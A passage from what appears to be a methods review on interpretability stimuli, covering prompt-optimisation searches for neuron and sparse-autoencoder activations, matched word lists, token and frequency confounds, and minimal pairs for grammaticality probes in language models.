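| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

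Almost all the prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, such as *for example*, *i.e.*, *eg* or *so if*. The neuron also responded to the Spanish *ejemplo* and to misspellings such as *exmaple*. A large enough corpus would probably contain these variants, but it would be much less likely to contain prompts that combine several of them, such as *ie example, if*. Thompson and colleagues think the neuron detects several phrases, so including more than one raises its activation. They compared the prompts with the 64 passages that most activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is close to the average for real text, the search found prompts with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the corpus passages.

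Many other kinds of prompt produced activations of up to about 5, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the neuron doesn't cover these prompts. The search looks for the strongest triggers, so it is poor at finding the range of weaker ones.

Even for strong activations, the label "example" doesn't make clear whether the neuron responds to certain words or to the act of giving an example. The sentence *She set a good example* would help to distinguish these possibilities, since it contains the word but doesn't introduce an example. EPO would return such a sentence only if it scored higher than the alternatives.

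The search was less informative for neuron 1000 in layer 3. It found prompts with activations above the corpus maximum of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not easily work out what the neuron was doing. The prompts contained words related to components, such as *nodal* and *subsystem*, list numbers such as *1:*, and the word *depending*.

Whether the search beats a corpus scan also depends on how strange its text is allowed to be. In a test on 50 random directions in each of seven layers, EPO produced stronger responses than a scan of 100 million tokens when EPO could use any text. When the researchers kept only the prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan produced slightly stronger responses.

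### Search on sparse autoencoder latents

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on 205 sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. They chose latents that differ in how often they fire, how many different words they fire on, and whether they fire on single tokens or across whole paragraphs. Counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, EPO activated 95% of the latents more strongly than the best corpus example did. It also beat GPT-4o on 97% of them, even though GPT-4o had the top corpus examples and an automatic label to work from.

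The upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is almost five standard deviations above the average for real text, going by the figures for Pythia-12B, so some of the winning prompts may be stranger than anything in a corpus. This could be one reason EPO did so much better here than on the random directions. The comparison is rough, though, because cross-entropy depends on the model used to measure it and latents are a different kind of target.

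Graham and colleagues also tried to make the text more natural. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts every 50 rounds. In another, the program freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second model fills in the rest. The fill-in version reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the latents.

Some of the prompts corrected a false impression from the corpus. The top corpus examples for one latent suggested it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but the search reached higher activations with famous people from the past. Another latent fires mostly on the number 1. Its automatic label was misleading, and the text GPT-4o wrote missed this pattern, but the search found it.

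The search can also meet its objective in ways the researcher didn't intend. In a separate task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to edit a story about a politician's healthcare plan, to make the model predict that economists would find the plan *rash*. The edited text mentioned shingles, fever and a headache, which made the word more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. The fluency measure agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of the texts, but it also rewards generic sentences and repeated words, since both are easy to predict.

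Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why searches of this kind so often fail. They first tested the gradient's shortlist on latents from Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest at each position, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom. The largest gains came disproportionately from the top, so the ranking is noisy but has some use. The gradient also gave low ranks to many tokens that would have raised the activation.

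They also found that starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Runs of GCG from the same prompt ended at different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation in the corpus.

The paper's method, ADAPT, addresses both problems. It builds starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the ones that activate the latent most. It then replaces tokens one at a time, drawing from the gradient's shortlist half the time and from the model's predictions the other half. It also reserves places for three separate groups of prompts, so that small variations on one early success don't displace all the others.

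Cardoso and colleagues compared the methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them and than EPO on 78.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO, which also optimizes prompts for fluency, because the score counted only activation.

They also questioned whether fluency is worth the loss in activation. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached, especially when the penalty was weighted more heavily. Three raters, one of them a co-author, then judged prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). The penalty did not significantly change the ratings, and ADAPT's prompts were rated higher than GCG's with or without it. GCG prompts with higher activation also tended to get better ratings.

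These ratings don't show that a reader could work out what a latent responds to from the prompt alone, because the raters also saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus examples. Prompts could get full marks only if they matched those examples, so prompts that showed the examples were misleading, like the ones about celebrities of the past, could have lost marks.

### Does search separate correlated properties?

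Cardoso and colleagues say that one advantage of search over corpus examples is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with them. This helps, for instance, when a corpus discusses some subject mostly in one language. The argument goes back to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert), which makes the same claim about optimisation.

In the linear model of confounding, a = b1·T + b2·C + noise, adding the target variable T does not change the activation if b1 is zero. Without a fluency penalty, nothing in the search then favors T, although the top corpus examples may often contain it. If the search finds a prompt that strongly activates the unit without T, then T isn't necessary for strong activation. For example, the prompt with *Exsample* shows that L10.N5 doesn't require correct spelling.

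When T does appear in the prompt, the researcher learns much less. T may raise the activation, be left over from the starting text, or be there because it makes the text more probable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give an example from an image model, where the optimised image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they optimised for several different images, some had no eyes, and they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture.

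A fluency penalty makes the problem worse, because text is more probable when it combines properties that usually occur together. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar effect in images, where stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but risk bringing back misleading correlations. With a heavy enough penalty, the gradient search would return the kind of passage that a corpus already contains.

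If two properties of a text both affect a unit's activation, the search will tend to raise both, and the result won't show how much each contributes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on a prompt that contains a date and a past-tense verb. The date might account for all of it, each might contribute 4, or the unit might activate only when both are present. To find out, the researcher has to test a date without the verb and the verb without a date. The search won't produce these texts, because neither would score higher than the prompt it already found.

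Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements for each token in a finished prompt and record how far the activation falls. This shows which tokens matter, but not which of their properties matter, because the researchers didn't choose replacements that change one property and keep the others the same.

EPO found text that strongly activated random directions in Pythia-12B, so a successful search is no better evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the model than a clear pattern in BERT's top-activating sentences was. This weakens a further claim by Cardoso and colleagues, that search avoids the plausible but meaningless explanations other methods give for random networks, because it constructs text that causes the activation. The text does cause the activation, but search can construct such text for random directions too.

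Search is better suited to finding out whether a certain kind of text exists. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to look for prompts that activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. It produced a prompt containing *Stark magnet*, a phrase that combines Marvel's Tony Stark with magnets and might not appear in a corpus.

### Optimised images compared with photographs

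Controlled studies with image models have tested whether optimised examples help people understand a unit. These studies predate EPO, but they test the claim about causes more directly than the work on text does.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one image, they were right 65% and 73% of the time. Experts did no better than other participants. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, and the task may favour photographs, since the new images were also photographs.

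Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. With optimised images as a guide, they chose correctly about 67% of the time, no better than with photographs or a mixture of the two. With no guide, they were correct 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63%. If optimised images separate causes from correlates, participants should have done better with them than with photographs on this test.

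In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the prediction task on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. In every model for which they produced both kinds of image, photographs helped more than optimised images. This was true even of a model trained to resist adversarial inputs, which researchers had expected to give clearer optimised images.

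The results may not carry over to text. An optimised prompt can be a string of word fragments, which might help a reader even less than an optimised image, but it can also contain something easy to recognise, such as a misspelling. The participants also judged only photographs, either unaltered or with a patch covered. A researcher who wants to learn how a unit responds to text that a corpus is unlikely to contain, such as the stacked phrases that activated L10.N5, has to search for that text or write it.

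## Matching word lists

A researcher who chooses the text can make the confounds equal before measuring anything. Psycholinguists often do this with lists of single words and call it matching. To compare concrete words with abstract ones, they look for two lists that differ in concreteness but are alike in other properties known to affect reading. In the linear model of confounding, matching sets the difference in C to zero. Any remaining difference in the response then comes from T or from a property the researcher didn't match.

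The values for each word come from published databases called norms. *LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) describes a matching program that includes norms for 262,532 English words. It gives frequencies on the Zipf scale, taken partly from film and television subtitles. It also includes concreteness ratings for 37,058 words, each rated from 1 to 5 by at least 25 people. Neighbourhood size is the number of words that differ from a given word by one letter, as *spoof* and *swoon* differ from *spoon*. The program also covers length, the frequency of letter pairs, the age at which people learn a word, and how pleasant they find it.

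### Pairs or whole lists

In item-wise matching, every word has a partner in the other list that matches it on each confound within a stated tolerance. Distribution-wise matching requires only that the two lists have similar values overall. The example below shows how the two can differ. All the words have five letters, the Zipf frequencies are invented, and words in the same row are not partners.

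| Abstract word | Zipf | Concrete word | Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 4.9 | table | 5.2 |
| pride | 4.4 | chair | 4.8 |
| mercy | 4.2 | bread | 4.7 |
| | | spoon | 4.1 |
| | | glove | 3.5 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, *truth* can pair with *chair* or *bread*, and *mercy* can pair with *spoon*, but *pride* has no partner and drops out. With a tolerance of 0.3, *pride* can pair with *bread* or *spoon*, but *mercy* can still pair only with *spoon*. The researcher must therefore pair *pride* with *bread* to keep all three abstract words.

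A researcher who matches only the averages could choose *table*, *chair* and *glove*. Their mean frequency is 4.5, the same as for the abstract words, but they range from 3.5 to 5.2 and the abstract words only from 4.2 to 4.9. A unit that fires only on words with a frequency above 5 will respond to *table*, and so appear to respond to concreteness. Equal averages remove a confound only if the response changes linearly with frequency, as the linear model assumes. Pairing each concrete word with an abstract word of similar frequency doesn't depend on that assumption.

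Matching words in pairs can still leave the two lists with different average frequencies. If every concrete word is 0.2 points more frequent than its abstract partner, all the pairs are within tolerance, but the lists' averages also differ by 0.2. This is most likely when concrete words are more frequent than abstract ones in the whole pool, because the available partners then tend to be more frequent too. The averages are therefore worth checking after the words are paired.

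With several confounds, a researcher can set a tolerance for each or combine them into one distance. Taylor (2021), in *Designing Stimuli (or Anything) Reproducibly*, gives the weighted version:

distance between a and b = √[ (w1·(a1 − b1))² + (w2·(a2 − b2))² + … ]

Here a1 and b1 are the two words' values on the first confound, in standard deviations, and w1 is its weight. Suppose frequency has a weight of 3 and length a weight of 1. A candidate that is 0.2 standard deviations off in frequency and 0.5 off in length has a distance of 0.78. If it were 0.5 off in frequency and 0.2 off in length, the distance would be 1.51. The researcher can use the weights to be stricter about the confound most likely to affect the response, but has to decide which one that is.

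### Searching for a matched set

Psycholinguists long matched word lists by hand, adding and removing words until the lists looked balanced. This is slow, and the researcher's hunches about which words will give the expected result can influence the selection. Programs can do it faster, but Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) show in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* that choosing balanced lists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on large cases. Most programs therefore look for a good solution, not necessarily the best one.

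MATCH builds pairs of similar items. When it gets stuck, as the researcher did after pairing *spoon* with *pride*, it goes back and tries another choice, skipping choices that can't lead to a better solution. SOS balances whole lists. It starts from a random selection and keeps swapping words to bring the lists closer together. In *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli*, Armstrong, Watson and Plaut (2012) modelled this process on what people do by hand. SOS uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a swap that makes the match worse, so that the search doesn't stop at the first arrangement that no single swap can improve.

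LexOPS builds matched sets of words one at a time. It picks a random word from one condition and finds all the unused words in the other conditions that match it, for example within 0.2 Zipf points and with the same length. It then picks one of these at random for each condition. If any condition has no match, the program discards the word and tries another. It repeats this until it has enough sets, rotating which condition supplies the first word. The random choices depend on a seed, so anyone with the code and the seed can reproduce the list, or change the seed to get a new list that obeys the same rules.

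Taylor and colleagues tested LexOPS on the designs of four published experiments that had used carefully matched words. LexOPS matched the lists at least as closely as the original researchers had on every control, and often more closely. One design had 38 concrete and 38 abstract words matched on 12 properties, although the norms for one property weren't public. So Cutler's fear that researchers would run out of words to match has not come true for a comparison as common as concrete versus abstract words. Finding enough words is still a problem when properties are nearly inseparable, such as concreteness and how easily a word calls up an image, or when norms cover only a few thousand words.

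For distribution-wise matching, it may be enough to draw many random samples and keep the best match. *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) uses an imaginary database of 1,000 faces in which the men's faces are wider on average. A program drew 50 men and 50 women at random 20,000 times and measured how much the two distributions overlapped, where 1 is complete overlap. The overlap for face width was between 0.36 and 0.60 in the first ten draws and 0.84 in the best of the 20,000.

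If men usually have wider faces than women, samples matched on face width must favour men with narrow faces or women with wide ones. Politzer-Ahles and Chen describe the same problem with words in *You don't need t- or F-tests*. If verbs are usually shorter than nouns, lists matched for word length contain verbs that are long for verbs and nouns that are short for nouns. The verbs and nouns then differ in length relative to their own word class, and they may be unusual in other ways as well.

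### "The lists did not differ significantly"

Many papers use a significance test to support the claim that their word lists are matched. Politzer-Ahles and Chen give the example of 36 nouns that average 8.3 letters and 36 verbs that average 7.7. A t-test gives p = 0.372, and the researcher concludes that length can't explain any difference in reading speed.

The test is unsuitable because it checks whether nouns and verbs in general could have the same average length, treating these 72 words as a random sample. But the participants read only these words, and the nouns among them are on average 0.6 letters longer than the verbs. Whether that difference matters depends on how strongly length affects reading, which the test doesn't measure. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) make the same objection in *A common misapplication of statistical inference* and add that such tests have high error rates.

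Short lists also pass the test more easily. Suppose that Zipf frequency has a standard deviation of 1. With 15 words per list, a difference of 0.7 points is not significant at the 5% threshold, so the lists would count as matched even though the words in one are about five times as frequent. This mismatch adds 0.56 to the difference in activation for the invented unit, whose activation rises by 0.8 per Zipf point. With 5,000 words per list, a difference of 0.04 points would be significant, although it would add only 0.03 to the difference in activation.

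Politzer-Ahles and Chen simulated reading times that depended on a word's length but not on whether it was a noun or a verb. They then split the words into two groups whose lengths did not differ significantly. Reading times still differed between the groups, significantly in some simulated datasets and marginally in others, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis included length. A researcher who left length out of the analysis would have attributed the difference to part of speech.

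Of 63 experimental articles in the 2017 volume of *Language, Cognition and Neuroscience*, 48% used a significance test at least once to check that words or participants were matched. *Tracking novel visual word learning via different methods* (2025) reports that two lists of rare French nouns were controlled for number of syllables with p = 0.096. The p-values were unnecessary there and did little harm, because half the participants learned each list by one method and half by the other, so a mismatch between the lists couldn't favour either method.

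It's more useful to report the size of the remaining difference, along with the source of the norms, the tolerances and the full word lists. Readers can then judge whether the difference could account for the result.

### Five thousand balanced selections

Even when lists are well matched, results can depend on which words they happen to contain. Liben-Nowell and colleagues measured the size of this effect for 1,081 one-syllable words. About 30 people had tried to identify a recording of each word while six other voices talked in the background.

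The researchers looked at a word's frequency, its number of competitors and its clustering coefficient. Competitors are words that differ from the target by one sound, as *bar* and *core* differ from *car*. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of competitors that also differ from each other by one sound. If the only competitors of *car* were *Carl*, *are*, *bar*, *core*, *care* and *call*, there would be 15 pairs. Three of them (*Carl* and *call*, *are* and *bar*, *core* and *care*) differ by one sound, so the clustering coefficient would be 3/15 = 0.2. Earlier studies with matched lists had concluded that high clustering makes a word harder to recognise.

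For each property, a program split the words at the median and randomly drew 50 from the low half and 50 from the high half. It kept the two lists' averages on each control property within 0.05 standard deviations of each other. A t-test then compared how accurately people had recognised the words in the two lists. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times with new draws.

| Property | Controls balanced | Draws with a significant effect | Effect across all 1,081 words |
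|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | none | 72.6% | yes |
| Number of competitors | frequency | 53.8% | yes |
| Clustering coefficient | frequency, competitors | 2.1% | no |

Frequency and number of competitors clearly affected recognition in the full set, but many of the draws missed these effects. Two laboratories that each made one draw would disagree about half the time on whether competitors matter, even with the same controls and recordings. Lewis and Vladeanu blamed much of their field's disagreement on the choice of control variables. These results suggest that the choice of words could also cause a lot of disagreement.

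For clustering, 105 draws (2.1%) produced a significant effect, but clustering made words harder to recognise in 41 of them and easier in the other 64. Liben-Nowell and colleagues conclude that the published effect probably isn't real, and warn that balanced lists can produce false positives. But a test at the 5% threshold should give a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so 2.1% isn't excessive. Balanced selection becomes a source of false positives mainly when someone can choose among the draws. The researchers showed this by searching for the most extreme lists after looking at the responses. For all three properties, including frequency, they found one pair of balanced lists with a strong positive effect and another with a strong negative one.

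### Regression instead of matching

Liben-Nowell and colleagues recommend leaving the variable continuous. The researcher uses words from the whole range, rather than 50 low words and 50 high ones, and fits an equation such as a = b1·T + b2·C to all of them. The regression estimates b1 while controlling for C, so the researcher doesn't need matched lists.

On the same balanced lists, the t-test was two to three times as likely as regression to miss a real effect. Much of the loss therefore came from ignoring differences between words within the low half and within the high half. Balancing itself did no damage, since regression did slightly better on balanced lists than on 100 words drawn at random, perhaps because a balanced draw always includes words from both halves of the range. Balanced lists also did better in nine of ten artificial datasets.

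So the study is stronger evidence against splitting the variable and running a t-test than against matching. A researcher can balance the words and still analyse them by regression. If the variable stays continuous, Taylor suggests drawing many random sets of words and keeping the one in which the variable and its confound have the least mutual information.

Regression also has weaknesses. If it assumes a straight-line effect of frequency but the unit fires only above Zipf 5, some of the frequency effect can end up in the coefficient for concreteness. Regression also gives an estimate when the concrete and abstract words barely overlap in frequency. If all the frequent words were concrete and all the rare ones abstract, that estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed line. A matching program would fail to find pairs, so the researcher would see much more plainly that the comparison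 is impossible. Matching is no better than regression when the frequency count is poor, since both leave some of the frequency effect behind.

When the confound's direction is known, another option, which Politzer-Ahles and Chen suggest, is to make it work against the prediction. If a unit responds more to frequent words and the researcher expects it to prefer concrete ones, the concrete list can contain rarer words. Frequency then can't explain a higher response to that list. The method doesn't work if it isn't known whether the unit responds more to frequent or rare words, and it can hide a real preference that is weaker than the frequency effect.

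### What to match for a model

Some of the norms psycholinguists use matter less for a language model. It receives tokens, so the number of letters or syllables in a word doesn't directly affect its computations, but the number of tokens does. If a study's abstract words split into more tokens than its concrete words, the model processes them over more positions, and a researcher who records only the last token compares the endings of abstract words with whole concrete words.

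The simplest control is to keep only words that are a single token. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, started with 261 nouns, balanced between concrete and abstract and between high and low frequency, and gave each of 13 models only the nouns that its tokeniser leaves whole. This left between 182 and 258 nouns per model, but only about 168 were common to all the models. In a version with other languages, none of the Chinese candidates passed the filter for one family of models.

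The filter also has to account for spaces. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for *dog* at the start of a text and *dog* after a space, and others for *Dog* and *DOG*. Wang accepted a noun if it was a single token either with or without the space. This rule is slightly loose, because a noun that is a single token only without the space would still split in the middle of a sentence. The words that tokenisers keep whole are mostly common ones, so results from a single-token list may not hold for rare words.

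In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 800 words and short phrases in 16 categories. They found that rare or specific ones shift a model's answers more and change less with context. Rare words tend to have more tokens, which might have explained both results, but the pattern remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on items with exactly two tokens.

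This makes token count an unlikely explanation, but the two-token items still aren't well matched. Among prepositions, the rule probably keeps phrases such as *next to* and drops words such as *in*, whereas among rare verbs it keeps single words that the tokeniser splits in two. The categories also differ in average frequency, from 0.22 per million for famous places to 1,756 per million for prepositions. Cho and colleagues treat frequency as part of what they are describing, so the difference isn't a mistake, but their lists can't show whether specific meaning has an effect separate from frequency. The words came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its list of rare verbs includes the nouns *apoplexy* and *balderdash* and the adjective *quixotic*.

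Frequency needs a different source, because subtitles show how often people encounter a word, and a model learned from other text. Researchers face a similar problem when people speak another variety of English. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words Unique to Singapore English* (2025) took its frequencies from a corpus of Singapore speech and, instead of matching lists, entered them into a regression with length, neighbourhood size and letter-pair frequency. For a model, the equivalent is its training corpus, which is available for some open models, such as Pythia, but counting the words takes a lot of computation. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) therefore used counts from C4, a large web corpus, for all the models it examined. In those counts, the most common word occurs 2.3 billion more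 times than the third most common, so a matching tolerance is more practical on a logarithmic scale such as Zipf than in raw counts.

Word lists for language models can also be matched on the length of each token's embedding vector, a property with no equivalent in experiments with people. A model computes the score of a possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector, entry by entry, with that token's output vector and adding up the results. A longer output vector produces larger scores, positive or negative, whatever the word means. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of possible answers to find which directions in the output vectors separate them, and kept only pairs in which neither vector was more than about 1.65 times as long as the other.

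Using the same word in both conditions avoids most of these problems. In Wang's main comparison, the model read a noun repeated up to 30 times, followed by a sentence opening such as *The word I keep thinking about is*. In all 13 models, the noun became more likely as the next word after the first few copies, then typically less likely as more were added. Word frequency can't produce this pattern, because a word is equally common whether the prompt contains three copies or thirty. It could only make the drop larger for some words, and a regression showed that it did so slightly. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) applies the same idea to tokenisation, comparing words that are normally a single token with the same words split into several. This is possible because a researcher can change how many tokens a word like *spoon* has, which can't be done with how common it is.

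### Controls for a probe on Pythia

Matching also helps with probes, where the shuffled labels that Tikhomirova and Wulff used as a control can't rule out frequency.

He and colleagues used stricter controls to study when, during training, the output vectors of Pythia models come to reflect word meaning. For each of 35 broad categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe on two thirds of the vocabulary to tell the category's tokens from all others, then tested it on the remaining third. In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the median score rose from 0.499 before training (0.5 is chance) to 0.874 at the end. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes could detect all 35 categories.

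The researchers then checked whether simpler properties could explain these scores. For each token, they recorded its frequency, its length, the length of its vector, whether it began with a space, and its type, such as lowercase word or punctuation. As a first control, they used a probe given only these properties. It did well on some categories early in training, but from step 512 the output vectors gave a higher median score.

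For the other two controls, the program sorted the vocabulary into bins of tokens with similar values. The matched-random control replaced each category with random tokens from the same bins, so a fake "animal" category had as many frequent lowercase words as the real one. The label-shuffle control shuffled the labels within each bin. If a tenth of the tokens in one bin and none in another were labeled "animal", the same was true after the shuffle, so a probe could use frequency as well as before. The program repeated both controls 20 times for each category. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did.

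A probe could also score well by memorizing words that appeared in both the training and test sets with different spellings. *Dog* and *dog*, for example, are different tokens with the same meaning, and 37% of the category tokens in the test set had a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word in the same set, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, with only 24 tokens from 14 words, fell to chance at every stage of training.

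These controls make it unlikely that frequency or spelling produced the overall result, but they leave a few gaps. The frequencies came from separate text, not from Pythia's training corpus. The researchers did not repeat the matched controls with the variants kept together, or on the larger Pythia model. None of the controls matched part of speech. A probe that had learned only to recognise nouns would still beat the random-token control in the animal test, since most of the vocabulary isn't nouns. This doesn't undermine the claim that the output vectors become organised by kinds of word. But to show that the vectors encode animals specifically, the probe would need to distinguish animals from other nouns with the same frequency and form.

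### Testing every eligible word

Psycholinguists match short lists largely because participants get tired. Tikhomirova and Wulff, who had no such limit, started from a collection of norms in which some properties cover 703 words and others 79,671. They chose 9,966 words with as many ratings as possible for 58 properties. Putting each word in 50 sentences gives about half a million short texts, or ten million tokens at 20 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues ran as many tokens to collect examples for their automatic labels. Every unit in the model can be recorded in the same run.

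When a model can process every word that has the necessary norms, researchers have little reason to choose 50 of them in advance. They can measure them all and match afterwards, for example by dividing the words into narrow frequency bands and plotting a unit's activation against concreteness in each. If the unit activates more strongly for concrete words in every band, frequency is a poor explanation for the difference. The plots will also show whether the difference appears only among frequent words, whereas a single pair of matched lists would give one average. With thousands of words, a regression can also fit a curve for frequency instead of assuming a straight line.

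A researcher can check the result for any unit by drawing matched lists 5,000 times, as Liben-Nowell and colleagues did, and reporting how much the difference varies between draws. This is particularly useful when testing many units at once. If one list happens to contain more words with positive meanings, every unit that responds to positive meanings will seem to respond to the target variable. Thousands of units could get the same wrong label this way, and a second draw would reveal many of these errors.

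Significance tests are also much less useful here. If the lists contain all the eligible words, and the model always gives the same activation for the same input, the researcher knows the exact difference in activation between the lists. The researcher then has to decide whether that difference is large enough to matter and what other property could have caused it. A test is still useful for judging whether the result would extend to words outside the set.

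Quick measurement also makes it easier for researchers to bias their choice of words unintentionally. In an experiment with people, they choose the words before they see any responses, but with a model, they may already have the activations for all 9,966 words when they decide to change a tolerance from 0.2 to 0.3. Liben-Nowell and colleagues needed a pool of only 1,081 words to find balanced lists that gave opposite results. The remedy is to fix the tolerances and random seed before looking at the activations, or to report the results for many seeds.

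Using more words doesn't fill gaps in the language or provide norms for properties that nobody has measured. A researcher also can't test every possible sentence. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a researcher wants to replace *butterfly* in *The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before* with a word that people learn later. LexOPS found four nouns of the same length with similar frequency and concreteness: *satellite*, *orchestra*, *champagne* and *machinery*. The first two fit the sentence, but someone has to read it to notice that the other two don't work after *such an enormous*.

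## Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The subject, topic and final name are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in a unit's response. Minimal pairs control every confound that the two sentences share, including those nobody has thought of, while matched word lists control only the confounds that the researcher has listed.

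Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the effects of the unchanged words. In the linear model of confounding, the difference in C is exactly zero for all properties of those words, including the ones that the formula groups together as noise.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the contrast only if that effect doesn't depend on other features of the sentence. If a unit responds to agreement errors only after animate subjects, the difference will be large for *cats* and zero for *casseroles*. Researchers therefore use many pairs with different words, often a thousand for each contrast.

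Researchers also have to decide where in the sentence to measure. The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the activations are identical until the two sentences diverge. At *annoy* and *annoys*, the activations differ partly because the tokens differ, regardless of what the model computes about grammar. Many studies instead record the last token, which is usually a full stop in both sentences. Any difference there must have come from earlier words through the attention heads. Another option is to change an earlier word, as in *Rachelle had bought that chair* and *Rachelle had bought those chair*. The error appears only at *chair*, which is the same token in both sentences.

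### From sentence probabilities to activations

Researchers first used minimal pairs to test what language models predict, without looking inside the models. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one contrast in English grammar. A program generated the pairs by filling in templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 passed 81.5% of the pairs, and individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time. SyntaxGym, an online platform that Gauthier and colleagues released in 2020, offers similar tests.

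The pairing is essential because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical, but people probably produce it more often than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) examined 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. Sentences in a pair tended to have similar probabilities because they mean nearly the same thing. Probability did a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences were unrelated.

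Even with minimal pairs, sentence probability is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. In *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), seven models much newer than GPT-2 averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP pairs, slightly below GPT-2's score. It would be surprising if the newer models knew less grammar. On a new set of pairs, a version of Gemma 4 trained to follow instructions scored 58.9% by sentence probability but 88.3% when asked whether each sentence was acceptable.

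Researchers therefore looked for grammaticality in the activations. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on every layer of GPT-2 to predict whether each BLiMP sentence was grammatical. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did the same with six Llama and Qwen models. The probes scored 97% on syntax, whereas the models scored 56.1% when asked to pick the better sentence. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples. As a control, the researchers replaced each sentence's activations with a fixed random vector and lowered a probe's score if it did well on these vectors. But random vectors contain no information about the words, so this control would not detect a probe that relied on vocabulary.

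Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe with stricter controls on 25 models. The probe's direction is the average activation vector for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. When both members of every pair are included, this equals the average difference within pairs. They tested each probe on new sentences and compared it with probes built from shuffled labels. For some BLiMP sets, they also tested it at the word just before the error, where the sentences may already differ but neither contains an error yet. At that word, the probe scored within three points of the shuffled version. After the error, the probes could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and a direction computed from one kind of grammatical error often separated them for other kinds too.

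### Scoring a single unit

The same subtraction works for one unit at a time. Here are invented activations on the final full stop for four pairs.

| Pair | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy / annoys Tim | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The waiter finds / find Brett | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The truck tips / tip over | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

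The average difference is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error is 0.08/√4 = 0.04, so the paired t-statistic is about 12. If the researcher ignores the pairing and compares two separate lists of four activations, the standard error also includes the large variation between sentences, so it rises to 0.62 and t falls to 0.8. With 1,000 pairs like these, both statistics would be large (about 190 and 13), but they would still rank units differently, because the unpaired statistic is higher for units whose activation varies little between sentences.

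Two of the subjects are plural and two are singular. If all four were plural, every ungrammatical verb would end in *-s*, and a unit that responded to the ending would score as well as one that responded to agreement. Mixing the subjects prevents this by crossing verb ending with grammaticality.

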